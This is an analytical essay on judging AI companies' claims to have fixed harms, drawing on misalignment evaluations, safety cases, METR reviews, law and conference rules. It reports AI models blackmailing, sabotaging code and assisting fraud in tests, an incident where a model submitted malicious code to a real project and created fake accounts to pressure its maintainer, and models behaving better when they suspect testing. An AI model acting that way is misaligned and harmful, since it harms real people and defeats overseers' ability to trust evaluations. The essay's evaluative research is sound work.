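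Anthropic trained only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas resembling the test. The run of perfect scores therefore begins with a model that had been trained on similar dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 also had a blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. A reviewer who said in late 2025 that Anthropic had fixed the blackmail problem would have been right about the score, but would have had much less reason to believe that the models had become more trustworthy.

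The later models' scores are more informative, although the researchers wrote that a score of zero on their current tests did not guarantee how a model would behave in other situations. New scenarios have continued to reveal new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

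### An attack on a real project

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

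In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested whether newer models did better. They built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also reconstructed the original incident in simulation. In these reconstructions, a model took over just as Mythos 5 was about to submit its code, with extra information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person.

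| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 exercises | Continued the attack in reconstructions of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Results excluded |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | No |

Mythos 5.1 looked 200 times safer than Mythos 5 in the exercises, but it often continued the attack in the reconstructions, even under conditions where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 refrained from attacking in both tests. A model may be much less likely to start harmful behavior and still continue it once it is under way. This matters because long tasks often require a model to resume from a summary of earlier work.

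Even that result is hard to interpret, because the newer Claude models more often suspected that their behavior was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they couldn't be confident that attacks fell because the models were better aligned rather than better at recognizing tests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model suspects a test in 90 of 100 runs and behaves perfectly in all of them, then attacks in one of the other ten. Its measured rate is 1%, but its rate when it thinks the situation is real is 10%. If suspicion always prevents misconduct,

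rate when unsuspecting = measured rate ÷ share of runs without suspicion

A perfect score is also weaker evidence when it comes from fewer runs. If a model makes no attacks in 100 runs where it doesn't suspect a test, a tester can be 95% confident that its true attack rate is below about 3%. With only ten such runs, that upper bound rises to 26%.

Suspicion can also inflate the figures. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and a model that believes no real people are involved may attack more freely. Its 32% figure could therefore be too high, although the attacks went beyond its instructions whether or not the targets were real.

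The difficulty may be growing. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cited Anthropic's audits of its next models. The company found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complained that Anthropic gave little estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. An author would need that estimate to correct the score.

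An author writing about agents in late 2026 should still cite the improvement, because an outside tester found the fall from 60% to almost nothing, and some of it may well reflect better training. A fair summary would give the rates, mention the reconstructions, and say that the size of the real improvement is unknown.

### Moonshot's smaller claim

On 23 October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) noted that fears of AI-powered hacking were growing at the time. Moonshot reported that the released model solved 81% of tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the cyberattack material (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and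 says it cut its hacking skills*).

The cuts lowered the success rate of Moonshot's model on the hacking tasks from 90.5% to 81%, removing about a tenth of its measured ability. Describing the same change as a doubling of the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, can make it sound more impressive. Even after the cuts, the released model's success rate is about two and a half times that of its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3% of the tasks.

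It is uncertain why the cuts did so little. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a great deal more training, much of it in programming. Finding flaws in programs takes many of the same skills as writing programs, so a company that wants a model to program well may be unable to remove its hacking ability by deleting documents about hacking.

Moonshot, however, aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks. The released Kimi scores below that, though the uncut version would have beaten it. Anyone who measures marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, could reasonably count this as a success, because a criminal could already download something slightly better. A paper on how much hacking help people can get from open models should still use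 the 81%, and add that the figure would have been higher without the cuts.

Outsiders can test an open model once they can download it. The American standards agency NIST had tested Kimi K3, which scored 32% on a different hacking test and beat the open model that had led in June. But to measure the effect of the cuts, a tester would also need the uncut version, which Moonshot had good reason not to release.

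### An error that companies corrected

Some fixes have been clearer successes. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The programs were rarely wrong about light-skinned men, but for dark-skinned women the error rates were 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at the Chinese company Face++ and 34.7% at IBM. That June Microsoft said a new version had cut errors for people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20.

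Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August. The error rates for dark-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Microsoft's 14-fold improvement was somewhat less than its best figure. They also tested two companies missing from the original audit, Amazon and Kairos, where the error rates were 31.4% and 22.5%. Microsoft and Face++ had shown that the problem was largely solvable, but it persisted in the other companies' products.

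Raji and Buolamwini reused the earlier photographs, so the companies might have tuned their programs to that kind of picture. The retest also came only two months after Microsoft's announcement, and in 2022 Microsoft decided to withdraw the feature. The best example of a fix that outsiders have seen last for years is still Google's block on the word "gorilla" in its photo app.

| Claim or measure | Tester | Delay before the test | Result |
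|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1's chat version not to recite text (2024) | Ma and colleagues | About nine months | Failed against someone able to alter the model |
| Legal tools with "hallucination-free" citations or none of the usual hallucinations (2023) | Magesh and Surani | Roughly a year | Failed as advertised, though errors fell |
| X's block on altered images of real people in revealing clothing (January 2026) | Reuters | Weeks | Held in part |
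| Training that made Claude agents behave better (May 2026) | Järviniemi and colleagues | Five months | Held in part |
| Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material (October 2026) | Moonshot itself | None | Held, with a small effect |
| Microsoft's correction of errors on darker faces (June 2018) | Raji and Buolamwini | Two months | Held |
| Google's removal of the "gorilla" label (2015) | Journalists | Eight years | Held |

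Unlike most of the others, the last two fixes had the advantage that hardly anyone wanted to undo them. Customers of Microsoft's program, for instance, gained nothing from its mistakes. Neither fix relied on a refusal to block harmful behaviour that the system was still capable of. By contrast, Llama still contained the books and Grok could still edit the photographs, and some people were willing to work to get at what each company had tried to withhold.

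The legal tools don't fit this pattern, since lawyers don't want invented law. The vendors' claims failed because they promised to eliminate an error that their method only makes less frequent. Moonshot's claim held because the company gave a modest number. But Moonshot's model could still complete four fifths of the hacking tasks, while the legal tools were safer than the chatbot a lawyer might otherwise have used. An author who recorded only which claims held would give Moonshot's fix too much credit and the legal vendors' fixes too little.

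## What evidence a mitigation claim should carry

Moonshot's claim was easier to assess than the legal vendors' because the company gave a number, named the test and compared two versions of its model. People in other fields have long had to decide how much evidence to demand from someone who says a danger is under control, and cipher designers have one of the strictest rules.

### An attacker who knows the defence

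In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of it. Only the key should have to stay secret, because an army can change a key much faster than it can replace a whole system. Security engineers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and they judge a defence by how well it works against an attacker who knows its design.

The makers of the MIFARE Classic, a chip used in transport cards around the world, ignored the principle. They kept its cipher secret for more than a decade, until researchers, including a team at Radboud University in the Netherlands, worked out the design in 2007 and 2008. The Radboud team showed how to copy cards. NXP, the manufacturer, asked a court to stop them from publishing, but the judge refused, reasoning that any damage would come from the chip's flaws, not from an article about them. Before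 this research, NXP could have truthfully said that nobody had published a way to break the cipher, but that was weak evidence of security because hardly anyone outside the company had been able to examine it.

For AI, the principle means that a static test can't support a claim about attackers, and that readers should accept nothing less than an adaptive test. Even an adaptive test may be too weak. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 published defences for image classifiers, which attackers can fool by altering a picture in ways people don't notice. The designers had tried to run adaptive tests, yet Tramèr's team got past all 13 defences. This weakness in testing was therefore known five years before other researchers broke 12 defences for language models.

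Unlike a cipher, an AI classifier has no key that its owner can change after a leak, so publishing its exact rules may do lasting damage. But a company can tell a few testers how the classifier works without telling everyone.

For fixes that hardly anyone tries to defeat, such as those for bias or invented court cases, it matters more that someone other than the developer chooses the test. A developer who chooses both the fix and the measure can end up improving only the measure, as happened with word embeddings.

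### What the claim should state

Even a well-tested fix is hard to trust if its maker describes it vaguely. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies' safety claims are currently too vague to verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, but was giving her own views. She was writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, though her complaint applies equally to more ordinary harms.

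Suppose a company announces that it has "addressed" dangerous advice about drug doses from its medical chatbot. The author of a risk paper can do almost nothing with this sentence. With invented details, a usable version might be:

> In October 2026, outside testers who knew how our filter works attacked version 4.2 of the chatbot in English and Spanish. The chatbot gave dangerous advice in 9% of test conversations without the filter and in 0.6% with it. The filter also blocked 0.8% of harmless medical questions. The testers' pay did not depend on the result, and other researchers can apply to us for the prompts and scoring rules.

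A reader can work out from the two rates that the filter removed 93% of the dangerous answers in the test (1 − 0.6/9). The 0.6% alone could mean that the chatbot seldom made this mistake even without the filter, or that the testers asked easy questions. Readers can use the version number, date and languages to see when a case falls outside what the company tested.

The share of harmless questions that a filter blocks helps predict how long the fix will last, because a company is likely to loosen a filter that annoys people. If other researchers can get the prompts and scoring rules, they can check whether the testers counted vague but dangerous answers as safe.

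The hardest part to arrange is a tester with no stake in the result. Testers need the company's cooperation to see how a defence works, and a company can stop cooperating with people whose findings it dislikes. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. That tie is much weaker than a fee or shares would be, but it is still worth disclosing, as METR does.

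### Safety cases

A short statement may be enough for one filter, but for a whole system engineers often write a safety case, a structured argument that they check for defeaters (reasons it might fail). Under the British Ministry of Defence's definition, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety case argues that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", so it can't cover a model in general.

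After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain put the burden of proving safety on the operators of offshore platforms. An operator must submit a safety case and may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted it.

A developer can argue that an AI model is safe enough in two main ways. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument, in which the developer shows that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. Once a model is capable of the harm, the developer has to show instead that its mitigations work.

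The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* offers developers a five-step method for this second kind of argument:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, who might attempt it, and what it is assuming.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop users from getting harmful answers, some keep dangerous users out altogether, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
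3. It collects evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, and has outsiders either gather that evidence or assess it.
4. It plans regular retests, since people keep inventing new jailbreaks.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify its claim, and gives the justification to outsiders to criticise.

These are recommendations, and no developer has to follow them. The institute also suggested publishing the final justification, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

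Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, followed these steps for an imaginary developer. Several of them worked at the institute. Their developer wants to show that an AI assistant won't help novices, people with little expertise and less than $30,000, to cause some large-scale harm. One branch of the argument runs from the main claim down to evidence as follows:

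1. With its safeguards in place, the assistant doesn't add more than a set amount of expected harm.
2. For that to be true, the developer's tests must not make the risk look smaller than it will be over the next month.
3. For the tests to be that cautious, the people attacking the safeguards must be more competent on average than the novices, have comparable resources and have good reason to try hard.
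4. As evidence, the developer shows that it hired attackers with a record of evading safeguards, paid them large sums for succeeding, gave them no shares in the company, and told them at least as much about the safeguards as a novice could learn.

The developer also avoids training its model on the testers' attacks, except through the routine patching that would continue after release. Otherwise the safeguards might work only against these testers.

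A critic can now object to something specific. For example, if the company paid its testers by the hour, they had little reason to keep trying after a dull first week, and the critic can trace how that affects the main claim.

### From hours of testing to harm

Clymer and colleagues also explain how to turn the testers' results into an estimate of harm. They measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards and add this to the time that a novice would need anyway:

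time with safeguards = time without safeguards + time spent evading them

Some novices will give up because of the time safeguards add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt a crime with an assistant's help. Without safeguards, the crime takes 60 days of work. Forty people persist that long and one in ten of those succeeds, so there are four crimes a year. Testers then find that evading the safeguards takes another 90 days. Only five people would persist for 150 days, so there would be an average of 0.5 crimes a year. With no assistant, the work would take 200 days, two people would persist, and there would be an average of 0.2 crimes a year.

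The assistant's marginal risk is therefore 3.8 crimes a year without safeguards (4 − 0.2) and 0.3 with them (0.5 − 0.2), so the safeguards remove about 92% of it. But suppose the testers were clumsy, and a determined novice could actually evade the safeguards in 20 days instead of 90. If 30 people would persist for 80 days, there would be three crimes a year, and the safeguards would remove only about a quarter of the marginal risk. This is why so much of the argument is about who the testers are and how the developer pays them.

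The researchers also simulated the release of a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards at once. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a developer who could respond within one month would act well before then. This argument works only for harms that take a novice a long time to cause. The researchers admit that it is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave open what to do about harms that happen too quickly for a developer to react.

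The example supports several of its claims only with expert judgement, and it describes its model of harm as a toy with highly uncertain numbers. Part of its argument is also out of date. In May 2025, the example argued that a model behaves in tests as it does in use, partly on the grounds that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Newer models often suspect that they are being tested, so a developer making the same argument now would need new evidence.

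Safety cases can also go wrong when their writers are sure of the answer beforehand. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the team responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had generally assumed it was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years, and that they had treated the work as paperwork and missed key hazards.

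### A low risk with weak evidence behind it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a similar argument about real models. In the part on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, Anthropic made eight main claims and graded most of them in words. For example, it judged that catastrophic harm from known misalignment was "likely to be mitigated", but that harm from undetected misalignment that affected a model's behaviour everywhere was only "somewhat likely" to be. Overall, it rated the risk from misalignment as low.

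Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

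METR found an inability argument more convincing than the argument from mitigations. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion about the models of July 2026, but it matters a great deal for their successors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model without safeguards would have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and that nobody knows whether its safeguards remove 10% or 90% of this risk. The residual risk is then between 0.01% and 0.09%, and a company could reasonably call either figure low. If a more capable model would have a 10% chance without safeguards, the same safeguards leave a risk between 1% and 9%. The company was right about the first model, but that is almost no evidence about whether the new one is safe.

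METR had reached a similar verdict in May about a different argument, in Anthropic's previous report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests had since indicated that the model couldn't do such work in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one.

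By November the margin was narrower. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Citing the October review as evidence that Anthropic's safeguards work would be a misuse of it, as would quoting "far from adequate" without mentioning that METR's best guess was a low risk.

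Anthropic deserves some credit for making this criticism possible. It published a 186-page report and listed its own limitations, including that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believed. It also disclosed an embarrassing eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, and raised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). During those months, anyone who gave the classifiers full credit would have overestimated their coverage, and outsiders could not have known.

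### Burdens of proof in law

A company that says it has fixed a harm is in a similar position to a borrower who says he has repaid a debt. In American civil cases, a lender who sues over a debt has to prove that the loan was made, but the borrower generally has to prove that he repaid it. This is fair partly because the borrower should have the receipts. The company likewise has the records of what it changed and where the change is running.

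In *People Over Wind* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide when developers may rely on mitigations. Coillte, an Irish state forestry company, wanted to lay a cable from a wind farm to the electricity grid. Silt from the work could have washed into rivers where the rare Nore pearl mussel lived. Under European law, officials first screen a project for likely significant effects on a protected site. If such effects are likely, they must assess the project fully and can approve it only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that the site will be unharmed.

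Coillte's consultants concluded that the project could skip the full assessment, partly because of measures planned to keep silt out of the water. The court ruled that officials may not count such measures at the screening stage. Needing measures to protect a site already suggests that the site is at risk. The measures could still count in the full assessment, where experts can check whether they will work.

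One drawback of the ruling is that a builder with an excellent silt trap must still pay for a full assessment. The court limited the ruling in another Irish case, *Eco Advocacy* (2023), holding that officials may count features that are standard in that kind of project and that the builder would include at any site. The drainage system in a housing estate can qualify even though it also cleans the water. By the same test, a car's brakes would count, but a chatbot's filter might not.

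American courts normally drop a case when nothing remains to decide. But under the doctrine of voluntary cessation, a defendant who stops the disputed conduct after being sued must show that it can't reasonably be expected to start again. The Supreme Court called this a "heavy burden" in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a case about a company that had repeatedly discharged too much mercury into a river. Without the rule, a defendant could stop when sued, get the case dismissed, and then carry on.

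The court applied the rule to the government in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, had sued over being put on the No Fly List. The government took him off and declared that it wouldn't relist him based on the information it then had. All nine justices found this insufficient, because the government hadn't said why it had listed him, so nobody could tell whether he might be relisted for doing the same things.

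A defendant can meet the burden, however. In *Already v. Nike* (2013), Nike had accused a smaller company of copying a shoe, and the smaller company responded by challenging Nike's trademark. Nike then promised, permanently and unconditionally, not to sue over any of the smaller company's existing designs or close imitations of them. The court dismissed the case because nobody could identify a shoe the smaller company planned to make that the promise didn't cover. Similarly, a reader has much more reason to expect an AI company's filter to last if the company promises its customers in a contract to keep the filter running on every future version of its product than if it announces in a post that the filter now exists.

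The comparison is imperfect because companies rarely patch a model intending to remove the patch once critics lose interest. But a patch can lapse by accident when the company releases a new model, and this leaves users as exposed to the harmful answer as deliberate removal would.

### An advertised absence of bias

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long required companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it. In December 2024 it acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people although it advertised millions of faces.

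IntelliVision settled with the FTC, and the order became final in January 2025. Under the order, the company may make claims about its software's accuracy, or about how well the software works for people of different races and sexes, only if competent and reliable testing supports them. It didn't have to prove that the software was unbiased or stop selling it. The FTC didn't need to measure how biased the software was, because it alleged that the company made its claims without the evidence to support them.

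The legal research companies that promised no hallucinations made a similar claim, though the FTC took no comparable action against them. The FTC's rules cover what companies tell customers, so they would hardly apply to an internal document like the one in which Google's reviewers asserted that its products avoided the problems of language models.

The burden of proof in these cases grows with what the claim is used to achieve. IntelliVision needed decent tests to support its advertising. Fikre's opponents needed far more evidence to end a lawsuit, and Coillte couldn't use its measures at all to avoid an assessment. By the same reasoning, a reviewer shouldn't have to prove much about a new filter to ask authors to add a sentence about it, but should need much stronger evidence to use the filter to stop the paper, because that is an attempt to end the inquiry.

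### What AI laws now require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of the most computationally intensive models and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, apply mitigations, and use outsiders to judge whether the mitigations work. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

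The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. But the ban doesn't cover statements that a developer made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely overrates its safeguards after a mediocre test might therefore avoid a fine, though one that never tested them would find it harder to argue that its confidence was reasonable.

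The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A false statement about biased hiring software wouldn't normally count. Congress could also override the law. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill would have displaced so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill.

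The European Union's AI Act is stricter about testing. Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) must carry out and document adversarial testing. These duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

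Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter promise mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or further training by users. Before putting a model on the market, they must also send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Few public mitigation claims describe such conditions, so readers have to guess whether a claim will still hold after, for example, the company releases its next model.

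However, companies send the full reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to deal with systemic risks. An outside author may therefore learn that a safeguard exists and that officials have received the evidence for it, but not what the evidence is.

### What companies can't prove or reveal

Companies can fairly object that nobody can prove a model will never do something harmful, because the possible inputs are practically unlimited and each test covers only a few. If critics may dismiss every fix that falls short of proof, developers have less reason to test their fixes.

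But none of the standards for companies' claims requires such proof. The FTC asked IntelliVision for reliable tests, and American courts ask what they can reasonably expect of a defendant. The hypothetical developer in the safety case only has to keep the estimated risk under a limit. Clymer and colleagues also warned against excessive caution, because evaluators who repeatedly "cry wolf" put needless burdens on companies.

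Testing can also cost more than a small developer or a volunteer project can afford. Without further testing, a developer can still make a more limited claim without misleading readers, such as "We added a filter in October, and nobody outside the project has tested it."

The more serious worry is that the evidence could help attackers. A full account of how testers got past a filter would show others how to do it again, and the exact wording of a classifier's rules would help people evade them. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require a company to publish either one. The AI Security Institute accepts that developers needn't share every detail with everyone. Under SB 53, companies may remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the removals as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete version for five years.

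Companies also withhold information for reasons unrelated to attackers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access and then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast, but the removal leaves readers unable to check the conclusions.

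Redaction can also make a mitigation look better than it is. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment, it read an internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had only good reasons for leaving those examples out, but anyone who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring.

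METR's terms partly remedy this by letting METR disclose that a company has removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. In the November assessment, METR listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its word. Cotra thinks evaluators should share as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. She accepts that perfect openness isn't possible, and says METR didn't share the prompts and code from an earlier investigation.

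If a company won't show its evidence even to a tester who has promised to keep it confidential, a risk paper can report only that the company says it has a fix.

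## What publication rules ask of authors and reviewers

Whether a risk paper has to mention a company's fix depends partly on where its authors submit it. Most AI research appears at conferences, whose organisers write their own rules and often change them from year to year. The organisers of several leading conferences ask authors what harm their own work could do, but they wrote these questions mainly for people who build systems. The questions are awkward to apply to a paper about the dangers of somebody else's technology.

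### Current conference rules

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest AI conferences, has authors fill in a checklist and rejects papers that leave it out without reviewing them. One question is whether the paper discusses possible harm to society. Authors may answer no if they explain why, and this generally isn't a ground for rejection. If the work could cause harm, NeurIPS tells authors that they "could also discuss possible mitigation strategies", such as releasing a model only to approved users or publishing a defence along with an attack, but it doesn't require them to.

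The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the research on language models, comes a little closer to requiring citations. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to those conferences, advises authors to "consider citing previous work on relevant mitigation strategies" for the risks of their work. Here too, authors may answer no if they give a reason. They risk rejection only if they systematically fail to answer the questions or justify their answers.

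USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, had the strictest rule of the three. For 2026, it required an ethics appendix in which authors described the harms their research might do, what they had done to reduce them, and which harms remained. For 2027, it has made the appendix optional, though reviewers may still ask for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds.

| Conference rules | Discussion of harm | Discussion of mitigations | What authors can't leave out |
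|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Expected, but authors may decline with a reason | Optional | The checklist |
| ACL Rolling Review | Expected, but authors may decline with a reason | Optional, with advice to cite earlier work | Answers and justifications |
| USENIX Security 2026 | Required | Required | The ethics appendix |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | No separate rule | Nothing specific to ethics |

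None of these organisers lists an existing mitigation as a reason to reject a paper about a harm. They don't forbid the objection either, so ordinary reviewers have to decide how much weight to give it. At ACL conferences, at least, ethics reviewers are the wrong people to raise it, because the ACL Ethics Committee wants ethics chairs to judge how authors did their research and leave its scientific quality to others. At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, although the conference's chairs can in extreme cases.

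NeurIPS tells reviewers that a paper reporting a negative result, such as a finding that a popular method fails, "need not identify a path to mitigate the negative finding". Reviewers therefore could not apply a rule of "no problem without a solution" to such papers. Authors must still show that the result is surprising and important, which NeurIPS treats as a high bar.

NeurIPS also expects reviewers to support their complaints. Under its handbook, for example, a reviewer who thinks a paper isn't new should provide references, because authors can't fairly be expected to answer a vague objection. Jeff Dean's email about *Stochastic Parrots* named no studies, so it would not have met that standard.

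The rules are weaker on conflicts of interest. NeurIPS and USENIX keep reviewers away from papers by their colleagues, recent co-authors and close friends. Neither conference's list of conflicts mentions reviewers whose employer makes the system that a paper criticises. An engineer at an AI company could therefore review an outsider's paper about the company's chatbot.

### Work that is too recent

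A mitigation may appear while authors are finishing their paper, so NeurIPS sets a cutoff date. For the 2026 conference, work that went online after 1 March counted as "contemporaneous", which meant reviewers shouldn't reject a paper because of how it compared with that work. NeurIPS still expected authors to cite and discuss such work, and to compare results where feasible.

USENIX sets no cutoff date and requires authors to relate their paper to all the relevant work they know of. This requirement is similar to Carnap's rule of total evidence, which also covers only the evidence a person has. The USENIX requirement is hard to enforce because a reviewer can't tell what an author knew.

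NeurIPS presumably set its cutoff date with rival inventions in mind, but the same policy suits mitigations. Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its classifiers was out of date within a week of the public challenge, and no author could keep a paper current at that pace. With a fixed cutoff, the author must give an accurate account up to that day, and readers know to look for anything newer.

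### What authors write when someone asks

NeurIPS tried a stronger requirement in 2020, when it made authors include a statement on the broader impact of their research. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected all 1,898 of them. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) studied a sample of 300 and found that some authors also recommended ways to reduce the harms they foresaw, without being specifically told to. NeurIPS no longer requires a separate statement.

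There is better evidence about the ACL checklist, because ACL conferences began publishing authors' answers with EMNLP 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the answers for 3,214 papers and found that 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. Among those who answered "no" to that question, about one in six gave no reason. Across all questions, roughly 45% of the explanations for a "no" in the main part of the conference were blank or no longer than ten words.

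Jinnath and Zhao think that nobody should dismiss the question about risks. That seems too strict, because ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be basic research without a particular use, and a paper on the grammar of medieval Latin may have no risks worth a paragraph. Ten words can also be enough to explain that a study had no human participants. But the blank answers are hard to excuse, and some authors who answered yes pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical matters. All of these papers had been accepted, so reviewers evidently let such answers pass.

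USENIX enforced its rule far more firmly. When the ethics section became mandatory for the 2025 conference, the organisers rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly for leaving it out (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026, *Reflection, Education, Consistency*). Many authors hadn't expected the rule. Several of the 20 security researchers interviewed for the study warned that too much regulation would encourage people to have a chatbot write the section instead of thinking about ethics.

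A conference can easily check whether a section exists, but someone has to read it to judge its quality. A rule requiring authors to cite mitigations would have the same weakness. Authors could satisfy it with a paragraph of references they hadn't read, and readers might then believe that someone had evaluated the mitigations.

### Publishing after the fix

Under coordinated disclosure, a custom in computer security, researchers who find a flaw in a program tell its maker first, then publish once there is a fix or a deadline, commonly 90 days, has passed. When a fix arrives on time, Google's Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing its analysis, so that users can install the fix.

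Researchers in this field normally publish once a flaw has been fixed. A maker who asked a conference to reject a paper because the flaw no longer existed would be objecting to what the researchers had waited for. In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX told authors to state whom they had informed about the flaw and what happened as a result. It warned that it might reject papers whose authors had informed nobody before submitting and gave no convincing reason for the delay. The authors' duty was to give the maker a chance to fix the flaw.

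Project Zero also has good evidence that a patched flaw is still worth studying. In June 2022 its researcher Maddie Stone reviewed 18 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited that year before the makers had a fix. At least nine were variants of flaws the makers had already patched, and four were variants of flaws attackers had exploited in 2021. For all of 2022, Google counted 17 variants among 41 such flaws.

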